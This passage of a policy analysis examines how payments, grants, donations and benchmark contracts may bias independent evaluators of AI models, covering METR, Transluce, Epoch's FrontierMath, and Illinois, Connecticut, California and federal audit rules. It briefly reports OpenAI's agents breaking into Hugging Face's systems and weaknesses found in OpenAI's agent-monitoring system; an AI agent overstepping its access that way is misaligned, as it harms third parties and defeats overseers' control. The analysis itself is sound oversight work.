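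Two of Bak-Coleman's other examples depend on that missing period. A METR researcher who had recently left OpenAI worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI among others, and the earlier job doesn't appear in the report's AEF-1 checklist. Another researcher had consulted for OpenAI on the risk that AI could manipulate people's opinions and contributed to the company's safety document for GPT-4o, and later co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating the same model.

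However, the general duty in § 2.4 is wider than the checklist question. A job offer from the company under evaluation is surely a potential conflict, so an evaluator who hid one would arguably break the standard even if they answered every question truthfully. METR did disclose its employee's talks. But people filling in a form tend to answer only the questions on it, and the forum could close this gap by adding "or within the past four years, or in talks to do so" to the checklist question.

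Bak-Coleman is also right about competitors. The control clause mentions only the developer under evaluation, so OpenAI could in principle control an evaluator of Anthropic without breaking it. Goodfire comes closest to a real example. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025, and OpenAI named it as an assessor in November 2026. If Anthropic still has the stake, § 2.4(3) requires Goodfire to disclose it, but § 2.2 doesn't stop the assessment. The public announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The worry in such a case would be that the evaluator is too harsh on its investor's competitor. AI evaluators could borrow a rule from American heart specialists, who let an expert with ties to a competing manufacturer join the discussion of a treatment guideline but not vote on the recommendations affected.

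Bak-Coleman describes a hypothetical evaluator who gives his shares in a developer to his sister, who still works there, and then evaluates the company. None of the checklist's specific questions would cover this. The general duty should cover it if he considers his sister's wealth relevant, but that leaves the decision to the person with the conflict. A list of relationships to disclose would be more reliable, though including every friend would be unworkable in a field this small.

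Bak-Coleman's two remaining objections are that AEF-1 can't deal with future access and that it lets an evaluator's donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The first seems correct, and evaluators couldn't fix the problem by rewriting AEF-1. Section 2.4 could make them disclose that they hope to be invited back, but nearly all evaluators hope for that, and the developer would still decide whom to invite. The objection about donors is partly correct. Section 2.2 doesn't cover a foundation that owns shares in the developer, because the foundation is not the developer, and § 2.4 applies only if the evaluator knows about the shares and considers them relevant.

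Except for § 2.2, these clauses rely on disclosure. In the experiments with jars of coins, advisers who disclosed a conflict gave more exaggerated advice, so an evaluator could comply fully with AEF-1 and still leave readers little better protected.

### Gyges's case against METR

SE Gyges published the essay on METR in September 2026, soon after Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. Gyges answers the title's question with "No", for reasons ranging from METR's friendships to its lack of legal power.

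Gyges's most serious objection concerns social ties. An accountant would normally be considered conflicted after living with or dating the people under audit, and Gyges thinks a similar test would force METR to withdraw from assessing Anthropic. METR has acknowledged strong social ties, which supports the general point but doesn't show how many of the people assessing Anthropic have them. AEF-1 would call only for METR to disclose these ties, and Gyges praises METR's candour in doing so. Gyges also suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly, which would be cheap compared with most reforms.

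Gyges next argues that METR, with about 35 employees, few of whom evaluate models, is too small to keep watch on a company that employs thousands. The team for the November report was indeed tiny. METR's size is a reason to doubt how much it can find, but has no bearing on whether it reports its findings honestly, and AEF-1's conflict clauses don't cover staff size.

Apart from tokens, the financial argument is more indirect. The main funders of Coefficient Giving, a large donor to AI safety work, are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Coefficient Giving once funded the organization METR split from, and it later funded a programme at the RAND Corporation that gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving intended the money for METR from the start, but concedes that this can't be proved.

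Even if the suspicion is correct, the money would make METR lenient only if METR believed that the original donors want Anthropic to get good reports and would steer later grants accordingly. Some AI safety donors want strict evaluators because they are worried about AI. METR's standard reply, that it takes no funding from developers, is accurate but doesn't address a complaint about shareholders. AEF-1's control clause doesn't cover the complaint either, since a shareholder's charity is not the developer.

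Gyges considers the last objection the least important, but it may be the best one. Bank supervisors work for the government, and a bank can't dismiss them. METR can publish without Anthropic's permission, which many evaluators cannot do, but Anthropic can end the arrangement. The agreement announced in October, a month after the essay, dealt with publication and did not change Anthropic's ability to end the arrangement. Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, similarly told Curi that voluntary transparency by AI companies is good but depends on their goodwill. Some White House officials and AI executives also told Curi that existing evaluators are too close to the leading developers.

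### Whether any inducement has changed a finding

There seems to be no documented case of a developer's payment, gift, job offer or threat to withdraw access changing an AI evaluator's conclusion. The critics Gyges and Bak-Coleman describe conflicts of interest, some of them serious, but neither identifies a finding that would have been different without one.

The closest case to a gratuity is in the Frontier Risk Report, where METR acknowledged that its relationships with the companies had affected its process and some minor judgment calls. It also left out some unflattering claims, though it stood by its conclusions. An evaluator might leave out a claim to be fair when the evidence is thin, or to stay on good terms with a company, and readers who never see the claim can't tell which. This is a small, documented example of the sort of influence that gratuity laws aim to prevent, though it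 was not a gratuity.

Some evidence points the other way. In May, METR (2026) published a review finding that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the danger of models automating AI research. METR released both the original and updated versions of its review, with an appendix on the differences. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR and Redwood also reported weaknesses in the system OpenAI used to monitor its AI agents.

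METR kept its access despite these criticisms. Anthropic let METR staff in for eleven weeks from August, three months after the critical review in May, and OpenAI later named METR as an embedded assessor. A developer may want an evaluator that criticizes it, because its customers will give little weight to praise from one known for flattery. But METR takes no fees and has donors to support it, so its record is weak evidence about evaluators that would have to close if one developer stopped hiring them. The public also sees only the criticisms that evaluators decided to publish.

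The Gujarat experiment could measure leniency because other people measured the same chimneys again. OpenAI's arrangement might allow a rough version of that test, because METR works without a fee and Apollo usually charges one. If both examined the same model for the same risk, their results could be compared, much as researchers compared Moody's ratings with Standard & Poor's. A single difference between two reports would prove little, since the evaluators also use different methods, but a consistent gap over several models would be hard to dismiss.

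## Research funding: when a grant works like a gratuity

Suppose a laboratory publishes a favourable report on a developer's model in April, and in September the developer gives the laboratory $500,000 for research. The laboratory proposed a sensible project, the money goes into its general account, and the developer will decide next year whether to give more. A prosecutor treating this grant as a gratuity would have trouble establishing almost every element of the offence.

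The grant has a legitimate purpose. The laboratory will have papers, software and salaries to show for its $500,000, whereas nobody could produce any work to explain the consulting cheque in *Snyder*. The money also goes to an institution, while the federal gratuity statute covers only benefits the official receives personally. Finally, *Sun-Diamond* requires a link to a particular act. The grant may run for three years, during which the laboratory makes hundreds of judgments about the developer's models, so there may be no single act to link it to.

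The money can still work like a gratuity. The developer may have chosen this laboratory partly because it liked the April report, and the laboratory's managers will have next year's funding decision in mind when they write another report.

Grants can also bias a field without changing any researcher's judgment. Suppose five of ten laboratories tend to be strict and five lenient, and a developer funds one strict laboratory and four lenient ones. If the other five close for lack of money, the share of lenient laboratories rises from 50% to 80%, even though none has softened its findings. Gratuity law addresses the judgment of the person who takes the money, so it doesn't cover a funder's effect on which laboratories survive.

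### Drug trials and the companies that pay for them

The best evidence that funding shifts results comes from medicine, because most reports of clinical trials name their funders. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. In the table, a risk ratio above 1 means the outcome was more common in the industry-sponsored studies.

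| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

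If 60 of every 100 independently funded studies found that a product worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 76 of every 100 industry-sponsored studies did. The figure for harms is too imprecise to be useful. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for whether products work and low for conclusions.

Sloppy methods don't seem to explain the gap. The two groups of studies did about equally well on most standard quality checks, and the industry-sponsored ones did better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who got the treatment. Lundh and colleagues concluded that sponsorship leads to more favourable results through biases that the standard checks miss.

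But sponsors aren't assigned to studies at random. A company spends its money on products it already expects to work, so its trials should succeed more often than average even if everyone involved is scrupulous. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists less innocent explanations that the reviewers suggested, including how a sponsor frames the question, designs the study, analyses the data and chooses which results to publish.

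The fourth row of the table compares each study's conclusions with its own results, and the two agreed less often when industry paid. Spin is a likelier explanation than better products, because a good drug should improve both the results and the conclusions. However, this figure comes from only six papers.

More recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* looked at 409 trials with at least some industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. All the trials were heavily cited, and doctors may cite successes more, so both percentages are probably higher than for trials in general.

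*Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* pooled 49 animal studies of cholesterol drugs and found larger benefits in the independent ones than in the industry-sponsored ones. Yet 18 of 19 industry-sponsored studies had conclusions that favoured the drug, compared with 21 of 28 independent ones. A company has good reason to want accurate measurements from its animal tests, because a false success could lead it into an expensive human trial that fails, but it may still want the published paper to sound encouraging. AI developers have much the same mixture of motives, so their money may affect the wording of a safety report more than its test scores.

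All of these sponsors paid before the results were known, so none of the payments was a reward for a finding. A rule that covered only payments made in thanks for past reports would not apply to this kind of funding.

### Industry money in AI research

No study of AI research seems to compare findings by funder the way Lundh and colleagues did. Existing studies measure how much industry money there is and what it pays for. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that industry's presence in AI research grew from less than 2% in 2015 to more than 11% in 2020. Industry-funded papers drew more citations and were more insular in what they cited. Neither result shows that the papers favored their funders.

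Researchers need more than money from these companies. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) argues that universities are vulnerable because research into language processing depends on industry's data and computing. Disclosure is also incomplete. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), five of the seventeen people who wrote a prominent 2024 article on AI policy had commercial affiliations that the article didn't disclose, including one who was a vice president at Meta.

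The most detailed recent evidence comes from research on social media. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and their sister journals. They searched public records for authors who had recently worked for, worked with or received money from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. Joe Bak-Coleman, the lead author, has also criticized the AEF-1 standard for evaluators.

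Such ties existed for 49% of the articles, but a reader could have learned of a tie from only 20% of them. Of the 227 articles that declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie that the journal's rules covered. The most common tie was past collaboration, so the 49% does not measure financial ties alone. It also includes ties to one company in articles about another.

Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had a tie, and the top tenth of authors accounted for 79% of the years of company support. But authors who published six or more articles in these journals almost always had a tie. In a field as small as AI evaluation, a few grants could reach most of the people governments and journalists consult.

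Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that articles with ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and scarce in research on how platforms work. They did not test whether the funded articles reached more favourable conclusions. The difference in topics could arise because companies prefer to fund research on users' behaviour rather than on their own products, or because researchers interested in users find collaboration easier. An AI developer could shift attention in the same way by paying generously for studies of how criminals misuse models and never for studies of its own training methods.

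Their check of journal editors' CVs found funding that public sources had missed. Only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor appeared in published funding statements or lists of awards. The sample was small, but a register of grants to evaluators might miss most of them if it relied on what people chose to publish. A register that developers had to fill in from their own financial records would be more complete.

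### Donations from developers' employees

Transluce, one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors, is unusually open about its income. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated in November 2026, 6% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32% from those of Anthropic employees, all as unrestricted donations. The companies themselves gave nothing, and Transluce had not yet done any paid evaluations.

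METR turns away such gifts from AI developers' employees, and it isn't obvious whether refusing or accepting them is right. An Anthropic engineer may donate because they are worried about AI and want someone to watch Anthropic closely, and that donor would be disappointed by a lenient report. But an employee with shares loses money if a damaging report lowers the company's value, and then has less to donate.

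The pressure the donations create depends on how many people gave. If 40 engineers supplied the 32%, no single engineer could do Transluce much harm by stopping. If one founder supplied most of it, that share would be well above the 10% limit for a credit rating agency's clients. The policy gives the totals but not the number of donors.

The staff of OpenAI's closest rival gave Transluce about five times as much as OpenAI's own staff did, so if the money affects Transluce's work for OpenAI, it could make Transluce too harsh. With each evaluation it publishes, Transluce promises to disclose funding from the developer, the developer's immediate competitors and the employees of either. This policy is stricter on this point than the checklist in AEF-1.

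The policy also bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems, and counts a spouse's interest. Transluce owns no shares in developers and refuses funding that would give a funder editorial control. The definition of an employee leaves a gap because it covers only people who worked for a developer when they gave. Someone who donated Anthropic shares a few days after resigning would not count towards the 32%.

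Transluce may do paid evaluations for developers in future, which its policy allows if both it and the developer disclose the payment. In a fundraising appeal, Transluce said that earned revenue made up about 20% of its funding and that it hoped to build this into a sustainable business. It argued that donations would help it keep putting the public interest first when commercial incentives conflicted with it. On that view, donations help protect an evaluator's independence from its customers, whereas the usual worry is that grants compromise independence.

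### The FrontierMath benchmark

Epoch AI is a nonprofit that studies trends in AI. In November 2024 it announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. Most people believed that no AI company could see the problems. On December 20, according to The Decoder, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored 25.2%, compared with a previous best of 2.0%. The same day, Epoch thanked OpenAI for its support in a new version of Epoch's paper.

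Few people noticed that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath until January 2025, when a contractor complained on LessWrong that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologized in response to the post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. He wrote that the contract had kept Epoch from disclosing who was paying, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder.

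Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It could see all of the problems and the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch was holding back. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores, but could not show the problems to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.

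This account differs slightly from Besiroglu's. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name the company in public, but the contract had never stopped Epoch from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor. Epoch had told some of them this without naming OpenAI. The secrecy was therefore due partly to OpenAI's terms and partly to Epoch's own carelessness.

OpenAI's access to the solutions raised doubts about the 25% score. Besiroglu said there was a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train its models on the problems, and OpenAI has denied using them to guide o3's development at all. Some commenters wanted the agreement in writing. One contributor replied that a written agreement would not help much, because outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had kept to it.

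Other commenters thought repeated testing was a bigger danger than training. A company that owns a hard test can, unlike its competitors, run it on dozens of experimental models and keep whichever changes raise the score, without training on the questions. Epoch's lead mathematician thought the score was legitimate but said Epoch could not vouch for it because the set of held-back problems wasn't finished.

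OpenAI's payment for the benchmark was not a gratuity, because OpenAI paid before there was a score and got a product for its money. A computer program also marks the answers, which leaves little room for leniency. The harm came from secrecy and privileged access. OpenAI owned the benchmark questions under a contract, whereas KPMG had to get its regulator's inspection lists through a leak. A ban on gifts to evaluators would have allowed OpenAI's contract, but a duty to publish who pays for a benchmark and who can see the answers would have dealt with most of the complaints.

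Epoch promised to disclose industry funding and data access from then on, and to tell contributors about both before they started work. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* states that Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12 in June 2026, and that OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists two more FrontierMath projects for OpenAI in 2026, and paid model evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI in 2025. Epoch asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes, and tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants do.

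A newer programme puts a foundation between the developers and the mathematicians. In October 2026 the Simons Foundation (2026), a large funder of basic science, announced $15 million to help mathematicians cope with AI. OpenAI and Anthropic are partners, and some of the money will pay mathematicians to evaluate AI-produced research, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026). OpenAI's own collection lists 719 manuscripts they could check.

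The pledge followed a backlash against OpenAI among mathematicians, and Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) quotes one association's complaint that they "did not ask for this work to be done". If the foundation alone picks the recipients, OpenAI can't easily reward a mathematician for approving one of its proofs. But every applicant will know that a third of the money came from OpenAI.

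### Foundations with a stake in developers

Evaluators that refuse developers' money rely mostly on foundation grants, and some of that money is also linked to developers. One example is Coefficient Giving, a large donor whose backers have a stake in Anthropic, as Gyges pointed out in making the case against METR. It gave Redwood Research $36.6 million in November 2025. The following July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and Redwood was one of two organizations that OpenAI brought in to investigate. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI with two METR researchers.

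Most of Coefficient's money comes from the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. They also invested early in Anthropic. The *New York Times*, excerpted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026), expected their stake to be worth billions when the company went public on November 19, 2026. No more exact figure seems to be public.

The size of a foundation's stake in a developer matters. If a foundation held $3 billion of the developer's shares, a safety report that lowered the share price by 1% would cost the foundation $30 million, nearly as much as the whole Redwood grant. The foundation's grantees could work this out without being told.

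In this case the facts don't clearly suggest leniency. Redwood was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic's rival. Moskovitz has said publicly that Anthropic, and AI in general, are moving too fast for society to control, so he seems unlikely to want lenient reports. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, insists that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

The sums are likely to grow. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity and that its seven founders say they will give away 80% of theirs. The Next Web cites an estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees together hold about $370 billion for charity. A 10% annual payout would be $37 billion. This is one person's projection and depends on share prices, and only a small part of the money would go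 to evaluating AI.

It also means money for scrutiny will rise and fall with the value of the companies under scrutiny. If AI shares crashed, developers might cut their own safety teams in the same year that outside evaluators lost their grants. A foundation could avoid most of this risk by selling its shares early and spreading the proceeds across other investments. Some recipients hold such shares themselves. Epoch, for example, invests part of its own funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, and argues that the gains would come when its work matters most.

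A rule that barred only developers from giving would cover none of this. Transluce's definition of a developer includes affiliated bodies under substantially the same control, such as the OpenAI Foundation. Including a charity seems sensible when a developer's own board runs it. Including every foundation that owns some shares in a developer would be excessive, since most large endowments probably hold Google or Microsoft stock. For those foundations, publishing large holdings may be enough.

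### Six transfers compared

The table sets out how six kinds of transfer usually work when the evaluator is a private laboratory.

| Transfer | Purpose | Timing | Recipient | Who decides on renewal | Link to a finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract fee | Pays for a particular evaluation | Agreed before testing | Laboratory | Developer | Close, since the fee pays for the report |
| Unrestricted grant | Supports whatever the laboratory does | Any time, often once it has a track record | Laboratory | Developer | Rarely visible |
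| Free computing | Runs the test, or supports other research | During the work | Laboratory | Developer | Close for the test, loose for other research |
| Employee's donation | Supports a cause the donor believes in | Any time | Laboratory | The employee | Usually none |
| Commissioned benchmark | Buys a set of test questions | Before the models are tested | Laboratory, while the developer gets the questions | Developer | Indirect, through later scores |
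| Fellowship for an evaluator's staff | Pays for a person's training or research | Between evaluations or after one | The staff member | Developer | Depends on what that person has evaluated |

The fellowship is the closest to a gratuity because it benefits the person who makes the judgment. If a tester finished a mild report in April and the developer offered that tester a $100,000 fellowship in May, the fellowship would differ from a gift of a watch mainly in requiring some research. Section 209 similarly bars federal officials from taking outside pay for their government work.

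Anthropic has committed $150 million to place 1,000 fellows inside nonprofits, or $150,000 per fellow, though there is no sign that any of them will work for evaluators. Developers also give smaller benefits to people at the start of their careers. *Financial Transparency*, published by the research training programme MATS, records free access to OpenAI's tools worth an estimated $120,000 in March 2026. The benefit to each trainee is modest because many share it, and it can't be a reward for a past report if the trainee has not yet evaluated anyone.

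An unrestricted grant from a developer also resembles a gratuity if it follows soon after a favorable report. The developer gets no defined work in return, so the laboratory's past conduct is one of the few things the money could be for. The grant looks much less like a gratuity if the laboratory applied for it a year before the report. Most real grants will fall somewhere between these two cases, and the useful evidence would be who chose the laboratory, whether they had seen its findings, and whether laboratories that criticized the developer also received money.

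A fixed contract fee, a commissioned benchmark and the computing needed to run a test are purchases or tools rather than thank-you payments. Each has its own problems, but gratuity rules are a poor way to deal with them. It is unclear whether those rules should cover free computing for a laboratory's other research, such as the tokens METR receives, because it works much like the grants that Apollo refuses.

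An employee's donation is unclear for another reason, which is that the giver isn't the developer, but a developer could use its staff to pass on money. If the company reimbursed or arranged the donation, it would in effect be a company grant. Matching employees' gifts would add the developer's own money, which a strict rule would have to count.

The payment terms can matter as much as the type of transfer. Suppose a developer supports a laboratory with $1 million a year for three years and decides each year whether to continue. After the first year, $2 million still depends on its goodwill. If a mild report raises the chance of getting that money by 30 percentage points, and the two remaining years are treated as a single decision, it is worth

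0.3 × $2,000,000 = $600,000

to the laboratory. If the developer pays the full $3 million at the start and can't reclaim it, a mild report in the second year is worth nothing until the laboratory needs another grant. A rule could therefore remove much of the danger from grants without forbidding them, by requiring long terms, payment in advance and no say for the developer's product staff in renewals.

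### The case against banning all developer funding

A total ban would be simpler to enforce, but the field may be too small to do without the money. Transluce would have lost 38% of its 2025 revenue if the ban had covered employees' donations. Epoch approached several funders for FrontierMath before it settled on OpenAI, so without OpenAI's money the benchmark might have been smaller, come later, or never existed. If evaluators close, developers will still test their own models, and the public will have to rely on the developers' own accounts of the results.

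Berger argues that philanthropy has to fill the gap until regulators are ready, since "you don't necessarily want" developers regulating themselves. Berger runs one of the largest donors and so has an interest in this argument, but philanthropy does pay for a lot of scrutiny now.

METR does serious work without developers' money, and Epoch received $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026 alone. But few evaluators can raise that much from donors, and a new one with three staff and no reputation probably can't. A ban would tend to favour established groups that a handful of foundations already like. It would also give those foundations, including any that hold shares in developers, more influence.

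A cap is a possible compromise. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, says in *We are committed to transparency* that it takes no more than 10% of its yearly revenue from for-profit developers and charities acting on their behalf. It has also turned down contracts that would have restricted its right to publish. Losing a tenth of its income would hurt such a group but wouldn't close it. But the cap's effect depends on who counts as a giver. Transluce would easily have met FAR.AI's limit in 2025 because it took nothing from developers or their charities, yet more than a third of its revenue came from people who worked for them.

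## Laws and proposals on who pays AI auditors

METR's refusal of developers' money and FAR.AI's 10% cap are voluntary. Illinois law now sets some limits on auditors' pay, and a bill in Congress copies them almost word for word. The law and the bill both let the developer choose and pay its auditor, and neither mentions gifts or job offers. The federal bill would, however, have a regulator write further rules on conflicts of interest.

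### The Illinois audit law

In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require large AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The state senate voted 52 to 5 for the bill and the house voted 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers of the most advanced models to be audited starting January 1, 2028, if they have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The auditor checks whether the developer has written and followed a plan for managing catastrophic risks and published the reports the act requires.

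The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results. The developer also may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The auditor's report must name everyone who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest.

The act doesn't define a financial interest. The term can't include the audit fee, which the act expressly allows, so it probably means shares, loans and similar stakes. If Anthropic still owns part of Goodfire, Anthropic couldn't hire it for this audit, but OpenAI could. The rule applies to the auditing firm rather than its staff. If a member of the audit team owned $200,000 of the developer's shares, the firm would have to disclose that, but the act doesn't clearly require the firm to remove that person.

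A thank-you payment raises much the same problem as *Snyder*. If a developer pays the agreed fee, reads a favourable report and then sends the firm another $13,000, the state could argue that the developer conditioned the extra money on the results, because a harsh report would have brought none. The developer could reply that the two sides must agree on a condition in advance, and they had no agreement about extra money. Both readings are reasonable. The legislature could have avoided the doubt by also forbidding payments made because of the results. A payment directly to one of the firm's employees is even less likely to break the rule, which covers payments to the firm.

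The rule does not cover the next contract. A developer must hire an auditor each year, but it can replace a strict one after a single report without explaining why.

Only the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The penalties apply to developers, not auditors. One advantage is that an auditor who receives an improper offer can report it without admitting to an offence.

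The Attorney General may have trouble recognizing a lenient audit, because the developer can redact trade secrets and security details from the copy it gives the state. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it offers a model and for five years afterwards, so investigators could probably get it with a court order, but they would need a reason to seek one. The act protects employees who report violations in good faith, but a recruiter who noticed that the company was trying to hire its auditor might not have a violation to report, because the act doesn't forbid job offers.

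### Connecticut's pilot and California's new law

Connecticut's *Public Act No. 26-100* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026) creates a voluntary pilot program for certifying AI models, which runs from October 2027 to March 2031. The state's consumer protection department may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs) to certify the models. The pilot replaces a similar one from earlier legislation, according to the legislature's analysis of the bill (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026).

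Each applicant has to submit its own policies for staying independent and avoiding conflicts of interest, so the details of fees and gifts are largely up to the IVOs. The department can suspend or revoke an IVO's approval if the IVO turns out not to be independent, if its checks are misleading, or if a certified model causes harm because the checks were deficient. For an IVO that depends on certification for its income, losing approval would cost far more than any gift is worth. But officials may be reluctant to revoke an approval, because doing so would shrink a pilot of five IVOs by a fifth.

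A certificate is worth money to developers because they can use it as evidence if someone sues over an injury or property damage. They can't use it against the Attorney General or a state agency. A developer also loses the benefit if it behaved recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make a correction that the IVO required. Giving the IVO a gift is not one of the grounds for losing the benefit, though the other side's lawyer would no doubt tell the jury about the gift if they knew.

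California's SB 813 originally offered a much larger reward. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes a version that would have given companies immunity from civil suits over AI certified by a private body that the Attorney General had designated. A developer gains more from a lenient certifier when a certificate gives more protection, and full immunity is about the most it could give.

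SB 813 then changed a good deal, and by July 2026 its subject was a California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). MLex's *California legislature approves bill to assess AI safety risks* (2026) reports that the legislature approved it in August as a framework for independent outside assessments. The bill became law on September 9, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), though some accounts still describe it as having failed.

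### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill would create two kinds of check.

One is a yearly compliance audit, which checks whether a developer followed its own safety plan. It would have the same rules on payment and financial interests as in Illinois, and would apply to developers that, over three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The other is continuing assessment by a licensed IVO, which judges whether the plan and the developer's safeguards are good enough. It would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over the same period.

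The rules for IVOs are stricter. The Commerce Department's Under Secretary for AI Security would have 180 days to write conflict-of-interest rules. IVOs would have to report where their money comes from and review the independence of their own staff and leaders. An IVO could lose its licence if a change compromised its independence from the AI industry. Its lead assessor would also have to sign a statement that the IVO had no conflicts of interest, and the same rules would apply to subcontractors.

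| | Illinois | Connecticut's pilot | FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | FRONTIER Act, IVO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law, with audits from 2028 | Law, 2027 to 2031 | Bill in committee | Bill in committee |
| Who chooses the auditor | Developer | Developer, from up to five approved bodies | Developer | Developer, from licensed bodies |
| Who pays | Developer | Usually the developer | Developer | Usually the developer |
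| Barred benefits | Pay that depends on results; financial interests | Left largely to each IVO's policies | Same as Illinois | For the regulator to decide |
| Penalty for the developer | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Can lose the use of its certificate in court | Up to $1 million a day | Up to $1 million a day for breaching its own duties |
| Penalty for the auditor | None | Loss of approval | None | Loss of licence |
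| Who enforces | State Attorney General | Consumer protection department | Federal and participating state attorneys general | The same, with the Under Secretary in charge of licences |

The two halves of the bill differ on which side of an improper payment could be punished. A developer that paid its compliance auditor for a good result could be fined, but the auditor could not. The conflict rules for IVOs would bind the IVO, but the bill's list of fines for developers covers duties such as hiring an IVO and giving it access, and doesn't mention improper gifts. An IVO that accepted a developer's gift might therefore lose its licence while the developer faced no fine.

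The bill would also protect IVOs from most lawsuits. If a model that an IVO had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the IVO only for death or serious injury, and they would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. This protection might persuade more firms to become IVOs, but it removes much of the financial risk that is supposed to keep IVOs honest. Brundage and colleagues also support legal protection for auditors, provided the auditors follow established good practice and no liability gap results. The bill's immunity is broader because it depends on holding a licence rather than on doing the work well.

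The federal bill is better than the Illinois act at exposing a lenient report. Officials could see the full text and challenge the developer's redactions. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment, similar to the repeat measurements in Gujarat, to reproduce an IVO's findings, but the bill doesn't require any such rechecks. IVOs must report at least twice a year, so if the Under Secretary rechecked a random 20% of reports, each of the largest developers would face a recheck about once every two and a half years.

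The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is voluntary. Developers that sign it agree to have qualified outsiders test models that pose systemic risks, unless an exception applies, such as when a genuine search finds nobody suitable. The developer runs the search, so the EU also leaves the choice of evaluator to the company being evaluated.

### Banning gifts or relying on donations

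The simplest change to these laws would be to let developers keep paying auditors a fee, require that the fee be published, and ban all other payments and gifts. Credit rating agencies operate in roughly this way, with a $25 limit on what an analyst may accept at a meeting. The change would require no new source of money. It would also make thank-you payments like the $13,000 one clearly illegal, because they fall outside the published contract.

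A rule against gifts does not cover the largest payment, which is the audit fee. An auditor with a $4 million contract is more likely to be thinking about renewing it than about a gift of wine. Brundage and colleagues would add standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. A law could, for example, fix the auditor's appointment at three years and let the developer end it early only with a regulator's consent. This would delay the decision on renewal but not remove it.

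Relying on donations, as METR does, eliminates the developer's contract. But a law can't make anyone donate, and donors can lose interest just as clients can. Illinois needs an audit of every large developer every year, even if no foundation wants to fund it. Donations suit evaluators that choose their own questions better than they suit compulsory audits. A legal ban on fees could also leave developers in breach of the law because no charity would pay for their audits.

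### A common fund

Another option, and one that Anthropic has backed, is for developers to pay into a fund that hires the auditors.

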